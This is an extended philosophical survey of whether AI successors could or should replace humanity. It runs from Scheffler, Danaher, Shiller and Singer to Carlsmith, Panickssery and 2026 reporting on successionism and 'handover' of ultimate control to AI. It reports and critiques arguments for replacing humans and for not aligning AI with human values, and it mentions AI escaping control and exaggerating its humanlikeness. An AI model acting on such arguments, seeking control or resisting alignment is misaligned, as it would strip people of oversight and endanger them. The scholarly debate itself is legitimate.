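The philosopher Mark Johnston, writing in Boston Review in 2014, argued that Scheffler's view leads to an absurd conclusion. He reasoned that if our lives need humanity to have a future, they surely need that future to contain worthwhile lives. A future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy would be just as demoralising as extinction. But humanity will end one day, and the last generation will have no successors, so their lives will not be worthwhile. The generation before them will then have no successors with worthwhile lives, so their lives will not be worthwhile either, and the same reasoning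 applies to every earlier generation, including ours. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when the recruits run out.

Johnston avoids the conclusion by denying that value depends on the future in this way. In his view, eating, conversation, music and time with friends bring a joy that needs nothing later to justify it.

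Scheffler's defenders can accept much of this. Johnston's argument requires an all-or-nothing condition, while the conjecture is only that *many* activities would lose value. John Danaher, citing a reply by Antti Kauppinen in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks it unlikely that a distant generation's problems would completely undermine the value of life today. Suppose the last generation's lives lose half their value, and each earlier generation loses half as much as the one after it. Ten generations before the end, the loss is only about a twentieth of one per cent. But Johnston's objection does rule out the strongest version of Scheffler's view, on which nothing would matter without a human future. The more modest version still implies that imminent extinction would remove part of the value of present activities. Artificial successors might restore some of it.

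### Must the later generations be human?

In a footnote, Scheffler considers a case in which humans are about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on Earth. If this restored our confidence in our activities, what matters to us might be the survival of persons, or of beings who share our values, whatever their species.

Scheffler thinks such beings might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. He doubts we would find their emergence as good as the survival of our own species, partly because they would probably not give us a personalised relation to the future. He also thinks humanity's survival matters to us beyond the survival of our values, since we want humans to continue even though we know their values will change in ways we might not welcome.

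In the 2018 book, Scheffler describes humanity's survival as a chain of generations "causally related in familiar ways". Crocker (2021) quotes this phrase in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* and argues that culture matters more than the chain. He imagines that aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants without any knowledge of human culture. We might still love these people and wish them well, but they would not continue anything we had been doing. He then imagines aliens who crash on Earth during the last years of James's infertile world, eagerly absorb its culture and soon debate with the remaining humans whether Hamlet was really mad. Crocker thinks the last humans would regret their extinction less in this case. For AI successors, he thinks the answer depends almost entirely on whether they could be conscious.

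### Danaher's argument for artificial offspring

Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher in Galway, goes further and argues that artificial descendants might serve us better than biological ones. By artificial offspring he means manufactured beings who perceive the world and care about things much as humans do, but who are less fragile. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The argument has five steps:

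1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological offspring.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

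Danaher makes the crucial change before step 1, when he defines the collective afterlife in terms of "human-like beings", whereas Scheffler has human beings in mind. Danaher defends this change by pointing to the infertility case, where people despair over strangers to whom they have no close genetic tie. He infers that what matters is a similar way of thinking, with similar values and projects.

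The infertility case does not support this inference. All successors disappear at once in that case, so it cannot show which of their features people would miss. It shows that successors need not be our own descendants, but leaves open whether they must be human. Danaher also offers a more direct test, in which the next generation will be entirely artificial but share our values, and a catastrophe will destroy it thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause about as much despair as Scheffler's original case. It may well do so, but that would show only that people would want such beings to survive if there were no other successors. When Scheffler doubts that a new species would be just as good, he is comparing artificial successors with human ones, and Danaher's test does not show that people would be equally content with either.

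Danaher gives several reasons for thinking that artificial offspring would be better. They could pursue science and art tirelessly and with less weakness of will. They could survive long journeys to other solar systems without oxygen or water, which would help projects begun on Earth outlast the Sun. Creating them would not place the burdens of pregnancy on women, and they need not inherit genetic diseases or feel pain as we do. Danaher does not propose that people stop having children, and says that we could have both kinds of offspring. His argument concerns the meaning of our lives, whereas Derek Shiller's argument for replacement appeals to the welfare of the successors.

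He answers a range of objections:

- Artificial offspring might not be conscious. Danaher replies that we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, in other humans as well as in machines. But other humans also share our biology, whereas developers could train a machine to produce the behaviour alone.
- Improved biological humans might do just as well. Danaher answers that sufficiently improved humans would in effect be artificial, and that altering a human body is riskier than building a new being from scratch.
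- The project might waste resources or produce dangerous machines. Danaher agrees that these costs could outweigh the benefits, and claims only that there is a reason in favour.

A more serious difficulty is that the robustness that helps artificial offspring to outlast us could also make them less likely to continue what we value. Scheffler argues in the third part of *Death and the Afterlife* that love, achievement and humour have the value they do because human lives are limited. Danaher replies that the artificial offspring he imagines would still face accidents, violence and the loss of their power source. He also limits their abilities to the human range or slightly above it, so that they go on caring about our projects. But a being that could live indefinitely without pain might come to care about different things even if its intelligence were ordinary.

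### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a more cautious proposal. They regard human extinction as a great loss and want artificial successors only as a fallback, mainly for slow disasters such as runaway climate change or repeated incurable epidemics. So they only need to show that artificial successors are better than nothing, which is compatible with Scheffler's remark about consolation.

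Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her seriously ill daughter with a robot. Humanoid robots could learn to imitate particular people's voices, tastes and habits, and take on their memories as stories, images and sounds. Building billions of them would probably be impossible, so someone would have to choose which people to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave this choice to a machine-learning algorithm, because they doubt societies could agree in time. But people would still have to decide what the algorithm should aim for, so much of the disagreement would remain.

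Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would probably not be conscious. They argue that some value would survive anyway, because the robots could behave morally and extend human knowledge. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and guide evolution towards beings like us.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the article, asks whether the proposal accepts extinction too readily. The effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, including through work on AI safety. A superintelligent AI that had escaped control could also block the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop such an AI, but the commentary points out that a network that powerful should be able to save the humans too. The commentary still accepts that relying on prevention alone would be irresponsible, since prevention may fail.

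The commentary mainly doubts the value of successors without consciousness. It suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if the sleepwalker became a superb pianist or finished a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. For the same reason, a world of machines that kept improving at chess, science and art with nobody aware of it seems to have little value. The commentary concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. The sleepwalker example does not count against the plan to restart life, because unconscious machines could help bring about later conscious beings. But their value would then depend on whether a very uncertain project succeeded.

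### Which practices would survive?

Successors who closely resembled us would be conscious and would have learned their values and culture from us. They could continue our music, scholarship and political ideals, and laugh at some of our jokes. But other practices would lose their point. Danaher's robust offspring would not get cancer, so they would not benefit from cancer research, Scheffler's main example of a project that depends on there being a future. Cooking would have no purpose if successors did not eat, and much of family life would disappear if they came into existence as adults, as Danaher allows.

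People might still feel that something was missing if close successors replaced us. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that we care about humanity's future because we are attached to humanity, not because we want to contribute to it. Such successors could use our contributions, but they would not preserve what we are attached to, just as a new friend does not replace one who has died.

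Successors might also resemble us only in part. Unconscious machines that inherited our culture could perform Mozart and extend our mathematics, but nobody would enjoy the music or understand the proofs. Conscious beings with no interest in our culture would have experiences but would not continue our practices. Altshuler (2020) argues in *The Significance of Future Generations* that if another human culture completely replaced ours, the result would be much like Scheffler's asteroid case. He is more hopeful about gradual change, in which cultures merge and newcomers build on what they find. This suggests that AI successors who lived among humans for generations would preserve more of what we value than equally capable ones who appeared suddenly.

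Successors who were happy but shared none of our values would not continue any of these practices. A utilitarian could still welcome them because they were happy, but Scheffler's account would give people almost no reason to.

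## Arguments for and against AI successors, 2015 to 2026

Singer (2015), in *Doing the Most Good* (published as *The Most Good You Can Do*), came close to welcoming successors on these utilitarian grounds. He wrote that the replacement of our species by another form of conscious intelligent life "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He compared it with the evolution of human intelligence, which was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans. He thought that evolution may turn out to have been good from the point of view of the universe if human life is good enough to outweigh the suffering humans have inflicted on animals, and if life improves for both.

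Singer qualified this verdict. The successors must be conscious, and the words "in itself" do not rule out harms along the way, such as the deaths of people now alive. He added that even if machines killed every living human, this would be a very small part of the loss that Derek Parfit and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom see in the end of all intelligent life from Earth. The comparison does not excuse the killing. Singer's main question about AI is whether it will promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, itself included, rather than whether it will be friendly to humans in particular.

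### What counts as human extinction

Singer was relying on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention human beings. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), examines the implications of such wording in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). Torres notes that Bostrom has defined "humanity" with the same phrase. The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

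On either definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction", though Torres adds that people could still call this a horrible catastrophe. Two people may therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

Bostrom's definition requires intelligence but not consciousness, so a machine that felt nothing could qualify. Greaves and MacAskill's would exclude that machine if moral status depends on feeling. Neither definition settles whether replacement would be bad, because someone who counts AI descendants as human still has to explain why their survival would make up for the loss of biological humans.

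Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Torres sorts the remaining disagreement into three positions:

- On *equivalence views*, that is the whole story. If an AI persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children, nothing bad would have happened.
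- On *further-loss views*, Being Extinct is bad too, because of what would be missing. For many longtermists this is mainly happiness. They cite estimates of at least 10<sup>58</sup> possible future digital people, and eight billion deaths are less than one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of that.
- *Pro-extinctionists* think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them reject killing as a way of getting there.

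Torres applies these positions mainly to an AI that would have no moral value of its own, and their results for conscious successors are less familiar. An equivalence theorist has no objection to a peaceful and voluntary replacement. This is awkward for Torres, who writes against replacement but leans towards the equivalence view, though with some sympathy for a further-loss view called humanism. A further-loss theorist has to say what would be lost, since happy successors could supply happiness but only some of the things that Samuel Scheffler thinks people are attached to. The pro-extinctionist David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, would have as much reason to regret the creation of sentient machines as the birth of new humans.

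### Shiller's argument for replacement

Singer said only that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argued that humans should bring about their own replacement.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, unfulfillable desires and cruelty. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made life go well, and designers would not have to copy them.

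Shiller's main moral premise is the *Future Beneficence Principle*: if a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more as a result. For example, it is wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain. But large policies affect who is born, so many of the people who suffer in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, and the policy has not made them worse off. It must then be wrong because it means choosing a lower overall level of wellbeing over a higher one. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts a duty to avoid the lower level will find it hard to deny a duty to choose the higher. He adds that most big policies have both good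 and bad effects in the distant future, so we could justify very few of them if only the bad effects counted.

Shiller also argues that effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and he expects that artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do. He concludes that once this is possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give those resources to artificial beings.

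The replacement of humanity that Shiller defends would not require killing anyone. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones. Shiller rejects forcing this on anyone and allows that people may have a right to biological children. He calls replacement the good and decent thing for our species to do, but leaves open whether it is an obligation.

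Shiller answers several objections. If some imperfection makes life better, designers could give the successors the best amount of it. He thinks starting afresh would be easier than using medicine to perfect humans, whose bodies nobody designed for repair, and perfected humans would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial beings could add more, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities. This last concession weakens his thesis more than he admits. If a small human population needs almost no resources, the argument from finite resources supports giving successors most of the resources, but not human extinction.

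Shiller ends by saying that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio*, in which the assumptions lead to an unacceptable conclusion, so at least one must be false. He then asks which one they would reject. They could deny that we can create or recognise artificial minds, but he warns that this doesn't answer the moral question, which might arise again if we understood minds better. They could also say that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations, a view he considers extreme.

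### Attachment and the cost to the last humans

Shiller treats attachment to humanity as a source of bias that readers should try to set aside, like favouritism towards one's own sex or race. But attachment need not distort judgement in the way a bias does. Someone can agree that artificial beings would be happier and still want humans to continue. Singer and Bernard Williams disagreed about whether loyalty to a species is a prejudice like sexism and racism, so Shiller needs an argument for treating it as one.

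He could reply that loyalty to humans does not justify itself, and that it has helped people ignore animal suffering. That is a good reason to limit what people may do to existing beings out of such loyalty, but a weaker reason to create successors, who would have no complaint if they never existed.

Attachment to humanity also affects whether Shiller's principle applies, because it applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little. If people love humanity, its end will hurt them whether or not they ought to love it. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans must despair, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Scheffler's conjecture casts doubt on this, because it implies that people with no human successors would lose confidence in much of what they do, and company would not restore it. Successors who carried on human projects, like John Danaher's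 artificial offspring, would help more, but the beings with the best possible lives might not be the ones who cared most about those projects.

It is also unclear how small the sacrifice has to be. Shiller writes that humans would have to die out "in relative comfort", which suggests a limit on what the last generations should have to bear. If Scheffler is right, replacement might exceed that limit. But Shiller also thinks the benefits could continue in every later generation, and almost any sacrifice by a few generations is small compared with a perpetual utopia. On that reading, Scheffler's conjecture makes little difference, but the principle would require enormous sacrifices, and many people who accept the climate example would reject it.

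### Carlsmith on sharing power

Shiller asks which beings would make the best use of the world's resources. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more interested in how beings with different values should treat one another. *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the first essay in his 2024 series, discusses two documentaries. In one, a diver befriends an octopus. In the other, an activist spends thirteen summers among grizzly bears, refusing to carry bear spray, until a bear kills him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks the activist was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not return his sympathy. He wants people to approach AI with the same respect but more caution. AIs may be harder to read than bears, because developers will train them to seem human and the AIs may have incentives to exaggerate the likeness. He adds that an AI that kills people might be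 conscious, just as human murderers are.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) claims that people already have an ethic, though not a settled one, for living with others whose values differ from theirs. He claims that this ethic is "nicer" than both utilitarianism and Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. People who live by it do not mind a law-abiding neighbour who loves paperclips. A strict maximiser of anything, including happiness, would see that neighbour's house and land as wasted resources.

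This gives humans a reply to Shiller, since we do not usually think people should give up their place in the world because someone else would be happier in it. But the same ethic also protects AIs. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai argued for keeping power in human hands until we understand morality much better, because we could share it later, while a mistaken handover might be permanent. Carlsmith answered that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same reasoning to exclude the rest of humanity. He thinks that unless species matters in itself, the main arguments for including all humans also apply to the AIs we share the world with.

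Dai replied that excluding other humans would take away power they already have and would provoke conflict, whereas including AIs would give them new power. This distinction is reasonable while AIs have little power, but it would no longer hold if they gained more. Another commenter raised the problem that if every being with moral status gets a share of the future, anyone could claim more of it by making many copies of the simplest being that qualifies.

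### Panickssery's preference for her own kind

Carlsmith asks for a reason other than species to exclude AIs. Nina Panickssery thinks a preference for one's own kind is enough. In *why i am not a successionist* (2025), she grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. She simply prefers humans, as she prefers her own family, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not expect strangers to prefer her family, but she expects them to want the same freedom to prefer their own and to share her wish that the human species continue.

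Panickssery does not think humans should choose to be replaced just because their successors would be better. She accepts gradual improvement if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She might even accept computer simulations in which her uploaded family's descendants evolved at great speed, as long as everyone along the way lived a full life. She would also think it made sense to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable.

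One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Even if biology explains a preference, people still have to decide whether to endorse it. Panickssery can answer that most people do endorse love of their families when they think about it. A bigger problem is that her family example involves sterilising or killing people, which Shiller's proposal does not require. Doing either would wrong those people however good their replacements were. A closer comparison would be a family whose members freely decide to have artificial children, which is much less obviously objectionable.

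### A proposal to divide space

One participant in the discussion of Panickssery's post suggested that both sides could have what they want. The participant imagined Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who is impartial and wants as much value as possible, whatever it is made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years of Earth, and Gavin would get the rest.

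The proposal put the outer limit at 45 billion light years, but another participant thought we could reach only about 10 billion. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, Mandy would get about one part in 91,000 of the total if the limit is 45 billion, and a thousandth if it is 10 billion. Gavin would therefore give up at most 0.1 per cent of the space. Mandy might still be satisfied, since one participant wondered whether she cares about anything outside the solar system. Shiller's small human communities are a much less generous version of the same bargain.

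Another participant objected that present-day Mandy does not want to risk everything she cares about for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. Suppose that developing the necessary AI carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Mandy would be risking her family's lives for galaxies she has no use for, so offering her more of them would not persuade her. Gavin would accept far worse odds, because he multiplies the chance of success by an enormous number of future lives. Mandy might gain from AI in other ways, such as cures for disease, but the division of space gives her no reason to take the risk. The division could settle what people do with safe technology once they have it.

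The bargain also fails when people care about what happens everywhere. One commenter said that filling one part of the universe with vegans cannot make up for factory farms in another. The same commenter expected lasting disagreement over which experiences are acceptable for which artificial minds. If Mandy thought that Gavin was mistreating his artificial minds, it would not comfort her that they were far away, and giving him more space would make matters worse.

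### Successionism in 2026

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes some people who work on AI and support successionism, the view that handing the future to successor AI would be good even if humanity ends. Samuel recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement based on faith in what he sees as the universe's drive towards greater intelligence.

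Samuel attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "worthy successor", organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether humans should let AI carry it further. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them.

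By October 2026 Musk seemed to have moved closer to Page's view. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took the post as support for replacing humans, though it does not say that humans should disappear.

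Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term obscures a wider group of people who reject takeover by separate AIs but hope to become digital beings themselves. Some of them expect ordinary humans to live alongside these posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources. But a civilisation that controlled whole galaxies might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep a few billion humans, so the humans' fate would depend mostly on what the posthumans valued.

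A related debate concerns *handover*, giving an AI ultimate control over the future, whether or not humans survive. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies that he or his company supports handover. Support for handover need not come from impartiality. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who does not want humans to lose control, but thinks nobody can now prevent it and fears that the alternative is everyone's death.

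Several successionist claims rest on more than impartiality. The principle that equal interests deserve equal weight gives people no reason to serve a supposed drive of the universe, or to value intelligence apart from what intelligent beings experience. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who calls succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, and people may have good reason to delay it or influence how it happens. Faggella's argument is closer to Singer's, but it depends on the successors being conscious and having good lives.

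Samuel also reports that successionists think it is wrong to align AI with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. Singer's position gives a reason not to build an AI that cares *only* about humans. But he thinks the danger is an AI that does not care about sentient beings in general, so his position does not support leaving an AI's values to chance.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay from 2025, offers a psychological explanation for successionism's appeal. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but want to see themselves as good, and successionism lets them do so despite those arguments. This may well be true of some of them, but it does not show that successionism is wrong.

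Samuel replies that value does not come from "some cosmic vantage point" but is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". Like Williams, she denies that humans must be important to the universe in order to matter. This is a good answer to Verdon, but it is less effective against Singer and Shiller, because conscious successors' lives would be valuable to them too. To prefer humans, Samuel also has to defend partiality, the view that humans may give extra weight to what is valuable to humans.
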